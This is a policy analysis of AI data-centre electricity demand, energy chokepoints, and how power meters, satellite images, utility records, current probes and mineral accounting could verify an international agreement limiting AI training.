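Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA expects them to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That would raise their average power use from 55 to 114 gigawatts. The IEA also counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, which Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, compares to adding another Great Britain to the world's grids.

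The delays have not stopped growth. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50 per cent in 2025, compared with 17 per cent for data centres as a whole. But although investment has boomed since the IEA's first big study of AI in April 2025, the agency has hardly raised its forecast for 2030. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes this to bottlenecks in turbines, transformers, grid connections and new power lines, as well as in memory and advanced packaging. The memory shortage alone may last through 2027 or longer. It is hard to tell how many more data centres would exist if power were plentiful, because some of them would lack chips.

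### Power in China, chips in the United States

The United States and China have opposite shortages. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about a third of the world's electricity and 2.4 times as much as the United States. It plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union's total capacity. OpenAI has warned the US government of an "electron gap" and complained that regulation holds back new American power plants.

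The United States still has far more data-centre capacity than China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026 and just over 24 in China. The Chinese figure comes from records of more than 1,000 facilities, because published estimates differed by a factor of 15. If all the sites ran at full capacity all year, those in the United States would use about 11 per cent of the country's electricity, and those in China about 2 per cent of China's. Real use is lower in both countries, but the comparison shows why data centres strain the American grid much more.

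Even these capacity figures overstate China's computing power, since Chinese data centres do less computing per megawatt. In the Epoch AI study *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of the country's largest AI sites, an Inner Mongolia data centre owned by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat they could remove and inferred that four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Using Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the three buildings then running held about 113,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

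Horinger's estimated computing capacity is about 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of the range is only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 26 days at Colossus 2 and almost a year at Horinger.

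More electricity would not close this gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia. The main constraint for now is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. China already has more power than its chips can use, so restricting its electricity would do little at present to slow its AI.

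### What foreign suppliers could withhold

States rarely import much of their electricity, but many import the equipment or fuel to generate it. Of these, gas turbines have the fewest suppliers. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan make most of the world's large turbines. The three countries are allies, and their governments could jointly block sales to one country while allowing sales to others.

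Such a refusal would affect countries very differently. It could seriously delay Gulf states that want to host large AI data centres, because they generate most of their electricity from gas. China gets only about 3 per cent of its electricity from gas and makes its own steam turbines for coal and nuclear plants. The United States has its own gas turbine maker, GE Vernova, so American projects are more exposed to China's control of the yttrium used in blade coatings than to a refusal.

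A turbine embargo would also be slow to take effect. An installed turbine runs for decades, but it needs new blades and specialist maintenance every few years. By refusing parts, the supplier could gradually put it out of service. A determined buyer can also divert turbines from another project. In 2017 Siemens found that four turbines it had sold for a power station in southern Russia had been moved to Crimea, where EU sanctions prohibited it from supplying them. The turbines later powered two new plants there.

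Transformers are a bottleneck but not a chokepoint, because no small group of suppliers could easily cut off the United States, and China has a large transformer industry of its own. Wen Yonggang of Nanyang Technological University told Yew and Wen that the United States does not make enough transformers and depends on imports, including some from China. But factories in South Korea, Japan, Mexico and Europe also sell them. If China stopped its exports, American buyers would wait longer and pay more, but the transformers already in service would last for decades.

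Nuclear fuel looks more promising as a chokepoint. Mined uranium contains too little of the isotope that most reactors need, so enrichment plants have to raise its concentration. Russia has roughly 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and it used to supply about a quarter of the enriched uranium that American reactors bought. In 2024 the United States banned imports from Russia but allowed waivers until the end of 2027, and Russia responded that November by restricting sales to American buyers. American reactors kept running. They refuel only every 18 to 24 months and their owners buy fuel years ahead, which gives enrichment companies in Europe and the United States some time to expand.

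Some planned reactors, including several that technology companies hope will power data centres, need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent. For years, Russia was the only commercial seller of this fuel. That made the supply close to a chokepoint, but hardly any of these reactors have been built yet, so withholding the fuel would affect the power supply in the 2030s.

The war that disrupted helium supplies in 2026 also held up liquefied natural gas, a fuel for power plants, in the Strait of Hormuz. Gas prices in Asia and Europe rose to their highest level since the crisis of 2022 and 2023, and countries burned other fuels or paid more. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* still forecast that world electricity use would grow by 3.6 per cent in 2026, faster than the year before.

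All these embargoes are hard to aim at AI alone. A grid mixes power from every plant connected to it, so losing one fuel or a few turbines leaves less electricity for everyone. The government or the market then determines who loses power. AI companies can pay more than most customers, and a government that had broken an agreement to get ahead in AI would be unlikely to switch off its data centres first. To cut their power, a foreign supplier would have to cause a shortage so severe that it also shut factories and endangered hospitals.

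### What a government can do on its own territory

A government can directly limit the electricity that companies use within its borders. It can refuse a building permit or a grid connection, limit how much power a site may draw, and order the grid operator to disconnect it. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped connecting new ones around Dublin for several years. Both countries were trying to protect their grids and left existing sites running.

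A 2025 Texas law requires large new sites, generally those that draw 75 megawatts or more, to be able to cut their electricity use when the grid operator orders it in an emergency. An AI agreement could use the same equipment to keep a site's electricity use below a limit.

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is the best evidence of how well a government can shut down unwanted computing. In 2021 Chinese authorities ordered mining sites to close and power companies to stop supplying them. The University of Cambridge's estimate of China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from 46 per cent in April to zero in July. But by September it was back above 20 per cent, apparently because miners had moved to hidden sites and disguised their location online. The ban quickly removed the large, visible mines but missed many small ones. AI training would be harder to hide because the chips have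 to exchange data quickly, although a developer can split a run among several sites with some loss of efficiency.

Domestic controls like these would help a government restrain its own companies if it wanted to comply with an agreement. But they give other states no leverage over a government that decides to cheat, because that government would be operating the controls.

Political pressure also works against such controls. American developers want faster permits, and the federal government wants to win the AI race. Under an agreement, governments would have to restrict the electricity supply for AI, which they are now trying hard to expand, and each would want proof that the others had done the same.

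### A state that generates its own power

Any electricity-based penalty would be hard to impose on a state that has its own fuel, builds its own power equipment and already owns the chips. China comes close. It burns mostly domestic coal, makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, builds its own transformers and steam turbines, and enriches its own uranium. Foreign governments could make some of these supplies more expensive, but they could not cut them off.

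Even a state with a strained grid could find power for one important run. China's power stations produced an average of about 1,200 gigawatts in 2025, and American ones about 500. At the 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent used earlier, a cluster the size of Colossus 2 would draw about 1.1 gigawatts, which is less than 0.1 per cent of China's average output and just over 0.2 per cent of America's. A company may wait years for that much power because it must queue behind other customers, but a government that considered the run vital could move the company to the front.

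The power shortage in the United States limits how fast the AI industry can grow, but it would not prevent the government from carrying out a single large training run. Foreign states would need to restrict its access to chips to do that. Electricity gives more leverage over smaller countries that import their turbines or fuel, but most of these countries also import their AI chips, and withholding chips would be simpler and do less harm to the population.

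### Checking that a data centre is switched off

Electricity is more useful to inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for smaller runs above 10²². Any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors at first have continuous physical access. Under a provision that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, hardware has to be powered off if inspectors can't establish what it is doing, and they keep checking that it stays off.

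Confirming that a chip is off is much easier than finding out what a running chip is computing. A 10-megawatt site with its servers off might need only a few tens of kilowatts for lights and security, several hundred times less than when busy. Meters on the incoming cables would show the difference without revealing anything about the owner's software or data, so a suspicious government would find this kind of inspection easier to accept.

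The inspectors would also have to watch the backup generators and any power plant on the site, which could run the servers without drawing on the grid. They would need to count the chips regularly too, because an owner could move them to another building. Whole racks would be hard to move unnoticed, since a modern AI rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck, but staff could remove individual servers more discreetly.

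A switched-off data centre can start again soon after its government expels the inspectors. If the site held 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours and one of 10²⁵ in about three days. The other parties would have long to respond only if the limit were much higher, as a run of 10²⁷ would take more than nine months.

An agreement could lengthen the warning by requiring the owner to remove the site's main transformers and store them in another country. Replacements could take two years to arrive. But a large state could probably take a suitable transformer from elsewhere on its grid, so the extra warning might be weeks or months. Removing the chips would give more warning and would be worth the trouble if the site was to stay closed for years.

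### A cap in megawatts

An agreement could let a site keep running but limit its power. Inspectors could enforce the limit with a meter at the fence, without needing to know which chips were inside. But chips keep getting more efficient, so the same limit would allow more computing every year.

The computing capacity that a cap allows is

C = P / k

where P is the permitted power and k is the power needed for each H100-equivalent. As k falls, C rises. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems built since 2019, found that computing performance per watt grew by about a third each year. Nvidia's own chips give a similar result. Its B200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100 and is rated at 1,000 watts compared with 700, a gain of 75 per cent per watt in roughly two years.

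If an agreement limits a site to 100 megawatts, the site can run 100,000 H100-equivalents at 1 kilowatt each. The table assumes that efficiency improves by 34 per cent a year and that the owner always has the newest chips.

| Years after signing | H100-equivalents under a fixed cap of 100 MW | Cap that would keep the site at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100 MW |
| 1 | 134,000 | 75 MW |
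| 2 | 180,000 | 56 MW |
| 3 | 241,000 | 42 MW |
| 4 | 322,000 | 31 MW |
| 5 | 432,000 | 23 MW |

Under the fixed cap, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take 289 days in the first year but 67 days after five years. To meet the objection, the parties can agree in advance to lower the cap each year, as in the last column. They could also review the schedule whenever a manufacturer releases a much better chip, since the performance and power rating of commercial chips are usually public.

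Under a falling cap, a site that still had its original H100s in the fifth year could run only 23,000 of them and would have to switch off or replace the rest. This would encourage owners to buy new chips, even though the agreement is meant to restrain AI. If the agreement also halted chip production, as some proposals would allow, owners could not upgrade and the cap would hardly need to fall. A power cap therefore works best as an easily measured check alongside controls on chips.

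Better software would still let developers do more AI work under a cap on electricity. The IEA finds that the energy used for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year as both software and hardware improved. That figure covers the use of finished models and may not apply to training, but training methods are improving too. A limit on the number of operations has the same weakness, which is one reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms.

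The harder problem may be making a cap fair to both the United States and China. If the four buildings at Horinger have similar capacity, the three running ones can power about 215 megawatts of equipment. They hold an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, which works out to 2.6 kilowatts each. Some of that capacity may be spare, and the uncertainty in the chip estimate allows anything from 1.5 to 6 kilowatts. But at 2.6 kilowatts, a 100-megawatt cap would permit a Chinese site about 38,000 H100-equivalents and an American site 100,000. China would probably refuse an equal cap, at least while American export controls kept it from getting better chips.

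Negotiators could give China a higher electricity cap to compensate for its less efficient chips. They would then have to lower the cap as Huawei's chips improved, or sooner if China obtained Nvidia's. Inspectors would therefore need to look inside the servers to check which chips China was using.

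## What electricity use reveals about AI computing

A power meter can confirm that a declared data centre is switched off or within its power limit. Inspectors would also want to find undeclared data centres, and to know how much computing the declared ones have done and whether they were training a model. Electricity use and the heat it produces are good evidence of large sites and may become good evidence of training, but they are poor evidence of how much computing took place.

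### Finding a site by its cooling

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre needs enough cooling equipment to match its power use. Most of this equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres describes the features that distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories. Cooling units with fans on top line the walls or cover the roof, backup generators stand in rows beside the building, and a substation connects the site to the grid.

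Satellite images are easy to buy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million, but searchers can usually narrow the area first. When Epoch AI's analysts knew only that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land on Google Earth, then compared the new buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

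Analysts can also estimate a site's size from its fans. Epoch AI's model predicts the capacity of a cooling unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, and then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power that reaches the computing equipment. The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, and the water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft site, far too much for a building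 of that size.

By 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The 15 per cent figure mentioned earlier isn't strictly comparable, because it counts chips rather than capacity and Epoch AI has expanded the database since. The database concentrates on large sites in the United States, where Epoch AI can use news reports and building permits as well as satellite images. An intelligence agency studying a secretive country would have better images but far fewer documents.

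Only one open analysis has tested how small a data centre can be and still be identified in satellite images. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier to find data centres in such images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four sites are a very small sample. A classifier that found half of all sites that small would still miss all four about once in 16 tries. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure is based on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

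Cooling equipment gives some independent support for a limit of about this size. A 10-megawatt site usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, but it needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A 1-megawatt site more often has the kind of air-cooled chiller also used in hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100-kilowatt installation fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

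A 10-megawatt site is small by current standards, with less than 1 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Satellites should therefore find the sites that train the largest models today, at least if their owners have not tried to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an owner could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult.

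Thermal cameras offer a second way to look for data centres. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run constantly and its cooling keeps pace. But they doubt that satellites can tell an AI data centre from one that stores e-mail or runs a bank's accounts.

A search would also flag many buildings by mistake. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings and ten of them are undeclared AI sites. A classifier that found all ten but also flagged 1 per cent of the others would give inspectors about 1,010 buildings to check.

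### Steady loads in utility records

Electricity records could shorten that list. Offices and shops use much more power by day than at night, whereas a data centre's use hardly changes. A power company could search its billing data for customers with high, steady loads. A load of 10 megawatts is large enough to stand out.

Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average. There are also many ordinary data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which was probably too low even then because it left out many company-owned and Chinese sites.

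Satellite images and electricity records identify data centres better together than separately. A smelter has a steady load, as a data centre does, but looks nothing like one from above. A cryptocurrency mine is harder to rule out because it is also a building full of hot chips and fans, so inspectors would probably have to go inside. For smaller sites, neither method narrows the search much. A steady load of 1 megawatt could belong to a large hospital or a cold store, and millions of American businesses are big enough to use 100 kilowatts.

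Utility records also leave out power that a site generates for itself, and more American AI developers plan to generate their own. Satellites may help again in those cases, since gas turbines and their exhaust stacks are visible from above.

### From accelerators to megawatts

To judge what a 10-megawatt limit means for an agreement, negotiators have to convert between power and chips. Epoch AI uses a simple rule:

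site power = number of accelerators × rated power of each × 2.5

The multiplier covers everything else in the building. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the accelerators' own share at about 40 per cent of the power in an AI data centre. The rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and electrical losses. For 10,000 H100s, each rated at 700 watts, the rule gives

10,000 × 700 W × 2.5 = 17.5 MW

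That is well above the 10-megawatt figure used so far for 10,000 H100-equivalents. The lower figure fits newer chips better, because a site needs about 2.5 kilowatts for each B200, which does the work of roughly 2.5 H100s. That works out to about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

Estimating computing capacity from power use is less certain, because analysts also have to know which chips a site contains. A site that draws 10 megawatts could hold about 5,700 H100s. With B200s, it would have the capacity of 10,000 H100s, and with Huawei's chips, at the 2.6 kilowatts estimated for Horinger, it would have the capacity of fewer than 4,000. Epoch AI often infers the chip type from what the owner was buying shortly before the site opened. That works for Google or Microsoft, whose purchases are fairly well known, but it would be of little use for a site whose owner is unknown.

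Capacity also gives only an upper limit on how much computing a site actually did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that metering alone sets only a weak limit on hidden computing, and that it works much better when inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

### More computing below the same limit

A fixed detection limit weakens over time, as a fixed power cap does, because chips become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that chip efficiency is improving by about 40 per cent a year, slightly faster than the 34 per cent used earlier. The largest data centres show a similar trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months and the record for computing every seven. Power thus grows 2.3-fold in a year and computing 3.3-fold, which implies about 43 per cent more computing per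 watt.

The table assumes that satellites continue to miss sites below 10 megawatts, that the owner always has the newest chips, and that these chips run at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Years from now | H100-equivalents in 10 MW | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 14,000 | 21 days | 5.7 years |
| 2 | 19,600 | 15 days | 4.0 years |
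| 3 | 27,400 | 11 days | 2.9 years |
| 4 | 38,400 | 8 days | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 53,800 | 5 days | 1.5 years |

A 10-megawatt detection limit is adequate only if the agreement's compute ceiling is high. A single site just below that limit would need years to exceed a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations, even with chips from 2029, but it can already exceed a ceiling of 10²⁵ in a month. The strictest proposal starts monitoring at 16 H100s, so it covers installations that draw about 28 kilowatts, which nobody could find from orbit.

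Individual sites can increase their computing per megawatt faster than the average when their owners replace old chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's Omaha data centre has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028, which would be about 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt in two years.

In five years, satellites would have to detect sites of about 1.9 megawatts to keep finding those with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The classifier missed a larger site than that. Better images may help only a little, because buildings of this size tend to have ordinary-looking chillers.

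Controls on new chips would slow this erosion. If an agreement tracked every new accelerator from the factory, as most of the eight proposals would, the owner of an undeclared site would be left with old chips, and the growth shown in the table would largely stop.

### Telling training from inference

Inspectors with access to the hardware can use the current it draws to tell what kind of work it is doing. In each step of training, the accelerator runs a batch of data through the model, works backwards to calculate how the model's internal numbers should change, and then updates them. Running a finished model for users, called inference, requires only the first operation. During the update, the accelerator spends most of its time moving data to and from memory and calculates less, so its power briefly dips. This dip recurs with every training step and does not occur in inference.

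In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded this pattern with a Rogowski probe, a loop that fits around a cable and senses the magnetic field of a changing current. They clamped it around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 accelerator and took 10 million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 openly available language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. They recorded each model during inference and three kinds of training.

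A classifier then sorted the recordings in two stages, first separating AI work from everything else and then separating training from inference. It used 30 features that do not depend on the size of the current, most of which describe how strongly the current fluctuates at different frequencies. In tests on models that were not in its training data, it was right 97 per cent of the time.

An error rate of 3 per cent is impressive for five seconds of data, but it would be too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 17,280 five-second periods, so each accelerator would receive more than 500 wrong labels a day. Inspectors would have to wait for a pattern over many periods before acting.

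The experiment was also small compared with a frontier training run. The models had 4 billion to 21 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and each ran on a single accelerator, whereas the largest runs spread a much bigger model over many thousands. Gargiulo and Kulp have not shown that the method works on other types of chip. Data storage should be manageable. Recording 10 million two-byte readings a second would fill 1.7 terabytes a day for each accelerator, but the researchers found that they could reduce the sampling rate 256-fold with little loss of accuracy, which would cut this to about 7 gigabytes.

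A later experiment suggests that a classifier trained on one set of recordings may not work well on another. Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifier to new recordings of an H200 running a model as it read users' prompts. One version wrongly labelled 2.4 per cent of the recordings as training, and the other, which had learned from additional recordings, mislabelled all of them as training. Kimpson's sampling rate and filtering differed from the original study's, which may explain some of the errors, but inspectors' equipment would probably differ too.

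### Training in a whole data centre's power

Monitoring a whole site with one power meter would be much simpler than putting a probe on every accelerator. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) examines whether such a meter could detect a large training run. The accelerators in a run all calculate together at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this about once a second, so the site's total power rises and falls in a regular pattern. Inference usually lacks this pattern because users' requests come and go at random. A billing meter that reports every 15 minutes averages the pattern out, so the same site looks steady in utility records.

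The rhythm of power use during training is hard to track because it drifts. Each training step finishes only when the slowest accelerator does, so an overheated chip or a congested network link can change the pace for minutes or hours. Kimpson et al. borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a faint signal as its frequency changes.

1. The program divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
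2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It compares each frequency with the middle value for that frame and takes the logarithm of the ratio, L.
3. It looks for the path through the frames that has the highest total L, with a penalty of one for every step the path takes up or down in frequency.
4. It divides the result by the number of frames to get a score, V.

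V = (sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

A steady or slowly drifting beat gives a high score, but random fluctuations do not, because no single slowly changing path can follow them. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 that the researchers set to keep false alarms at 1 per cent.

With that threshold, the program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that operators did not try to hide. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent when the beat did not drift, but only 23 per cent when it drifted by 0.4 cycles a second. The program needed a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent.

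A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would still produce about three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that accumulates evidence over a whole day. The rule raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

All these results come from simulated power data. The researchers based the training simulation on published measurements but had to design the inference simulation themselves, and they have not compared it with a real site. Companies do not publish detailed power records for whole facilities. On a single accelerator, the beat was only a few watts out of about 370, because one chip does not have to wait for others. The strong signal depends on thousands of chips pausing together, which is plausible but still needs testing with a real meter.

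The method also detects a rhythm but cannot establish its cause. A customer sending requests at regular intervals, a large batch of test questions, or the control system that regulates a chip's power could trigger an alarm. If the agreement allowed small training runs, those would produce a rhythm too. An alarm would justify an investigation, but inspectors would need other evidence before accusing anyone of a breach.

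### Checking work against a declaration

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026), the operator declares every kind of work the accelerator will do, and inspectors record the accelerator's supply current during each. A monitor then flags any current that differs from these recordings. This method doesn't require a definition of what training looks like or examples of forbidden work, because under such an agreement any undeclared work is an anomaly.

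Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. An algorithm called an isolation forest learned the patterns these activities produced in the current. It repeatedly splits the data at random, and unusual recordings end up alone after fewer splits than typical ones. The monitor raised an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive periods looked unusual.

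The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the periods that contained undeclared training. On the day of the test, it detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm figure is limited evidence because the accelerator was idle for almost all of those 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour. No false alarms occurred while it was generating text, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of up to about six an hour. Even one alarm per accelerator every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,100 an hour at a site with 10,000 accelerators. Inspectors would have to combine the readings or monitor only a sample of the accelerators. Kimpson did not test a probe that covers several accelerators at once.

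The method also depends on complete recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor signalled an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was idle. Recordings from a single session worked poorly on other days. In one test using such recordings, the monitor flagged 29 per cent of normal text generation from other days, compared with 11 per cent from the same session. Inspectors should therefore record each kind of work in person, on several days. They should also run a known training job from time to time, because a monitor that raises no alarms may be broken.

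An alarm here means only that the chip did something the operator had not declared. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate before drawing any conclusion. When the accelerator ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time.

The model in the experiment had 168 million parameters and did three kinds of work. A company that serves dozens of models and replaces them every few months would have to keep making new recordings. The burden might be tolerable at a site that a treaty restricts to a few fixed tasks. It is hard to see how a commercial cloud provider could make a complete declaration, because its customers run whatever they like.

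### What the inspected state has to allow

| Technique | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Satellite images | None |
| Photographs from aircraft | Permission to fly over the area |
| Utility records | Cooperation from power companies |
| Vibration and noise sensors | Permission to place them near a suspected site |
| Meter for a whole data centre | Entry to install a sealed meter that the inspectors own |
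| Probe on an accelerator | Physical access to the servers, and probably a permanent presence on site |
| Check against declared work | The same, plus a full list of workloads and supervised recordings of each |
| Re-running declared work | The programs and data, and suitable chips to run them on |

Satellite imaging is the only technique in the table that works even if the state objects. Utility records are nearly as simple to use, but in many countries, including China, the state owns the main power companies, so inspectors would be relying on the government they were supposed to check. They could compare the records with satellite images and ask to visit any site where the two didn't match. Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing each facility with its design documents, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do.

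All the techniques for recognising training require equipment at the site, so they work only at data centres that a state has declared or that inspectors have already found. The state would have good reason to object to the most sensitive equipment, because researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover the design and parameters of AI models, as Gargiulo and Kulp note. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model would not want a foreign inspector's probe next to the chips that run it. A state would probably accept a meter that takes two readings a second from the whole site more readily, because it collects far less information. However, this technique most needs a trial at a working data centre, since all its results so far are simulated.

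## Whether mineral shipments could be used to count AI chips

Inspectors could use power meters and satellites to look for chips that are already running. They might also try to count chips as a state makes them, by tracking the minerals that go into them. Nuclear inspectors already track uranium and plutonium through material accountancy, which checks a declaration against measured inflows, outflows and stocks.

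### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies the method to one plant, or part of a plant, at a time.

1. The operator measures how much material the plant holds at the start of the period.
2. The operator records everything that enters or leaves.
3. At the end of the period, the operator measures the stock again.
4. Inspectors check the records, verify the stock themselves and calculate how much is missing.

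The calculation is

unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of a material, receives 50 and ships 40 should hold 110. If the operator finds only 109, one kilogram is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off.

The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to judge how large a gap matters. This is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for unavoidable losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium.

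The IAEA expects a measurement error of 0.2 per cent at an enrichment plant and 1 per cent at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel. A large plutonium plant can separate 8 tonnes a year, so an error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals, and check stocks more than once a year. Whole objects such as fuel assemblies are much easier to account for because inspectors can count them, and the count should match the records exactly.

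### The same sum for gallium

An AI agreement would need its own significant quantity. Suppose it is 100,000 H100-class accelerators, enough to complete a 10²⁵-operation training run in about three days. The IEA projection used earlier implies about 3.9 grams of gallium per H100-equivalent, so 100,000 would need about 390 kilograms.

That figure is generous because it covers a whole data centre, including power converters and lasers. The accelerator itself may contain hardly any gallium. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory analysis of a ground-up Nvidia A100, which identified 32 elements, including 4 milligrams of cadmium. The list includes no rare earths and no gallium, although one of the laboratory's procedures was meant to detect gallium. If an A100 had as much gallium as cadmium, 100,000 of them would contain less than half a kilogram of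 gallium.

The table uses the generous figure for gallium and the earlier high estimate for rare earths, which is 5 grams for a server with four accelerators.

| Flow | Yearly amount | Error of 1% | Accelerators that the error could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's primary gallium output, 2025 | 900 tonnes | 9 tonnes | 2.3 million |
| World output of high-purity gallium, 2024 | 320 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes | 820,000 |
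| US reported gallium consumption, 2025 | 19 tonnes | 190 kg | 49,000 |
| World rare-earth mine output, 2025 | 390,000 tonnes | 3,900 tonnes | About 3 billion |

The method would not work for rare earths. For Chinese gallium, the error is 23 times the amount inspectors would be looking for, compared with ten times at the plutonium plant. Inspectors usually treat a gap as real only when it is at least about three times the typical error. For China's output, a gap that size would be 27 tonnes, enough for about 7 million accelerators.

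Estimates of gallium production are not accurate to within 1 per cent. The US Geological Survey's yearly report first put China's 2024 output at 750 tonnes. The next edition, written by Schnebele, used a different source and gave 839 tonnes, 12 per cent more. The extra 89 tonnes could supply 23 million accelerators, more than all the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted. The revised figure also came out more than a year after the gallium left the refinery. The IAEA, by comparison, plans its inspections on the assumption that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days.

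American consumption is the only flow in the table small enough that the method might work, but the published figures are far from balancing. American users held 3.4 tonnes of gallium at both the start and the end of 2025. During the year, importers brought in 25 tonnes of metal and 110 tonnes of gallium arsenide wafers, which are about 48 per cent gallium, while users reported consuming 19 tonnes. That leaves about 59 tonnes unaccounted for, three times the reported consumption. Much of it probably became scrap or left the country as exports, for which the Survey has no figure. A treaty could require better records, but American mineral statistics are already unusually good.

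### Other uses, old stocks and scrap

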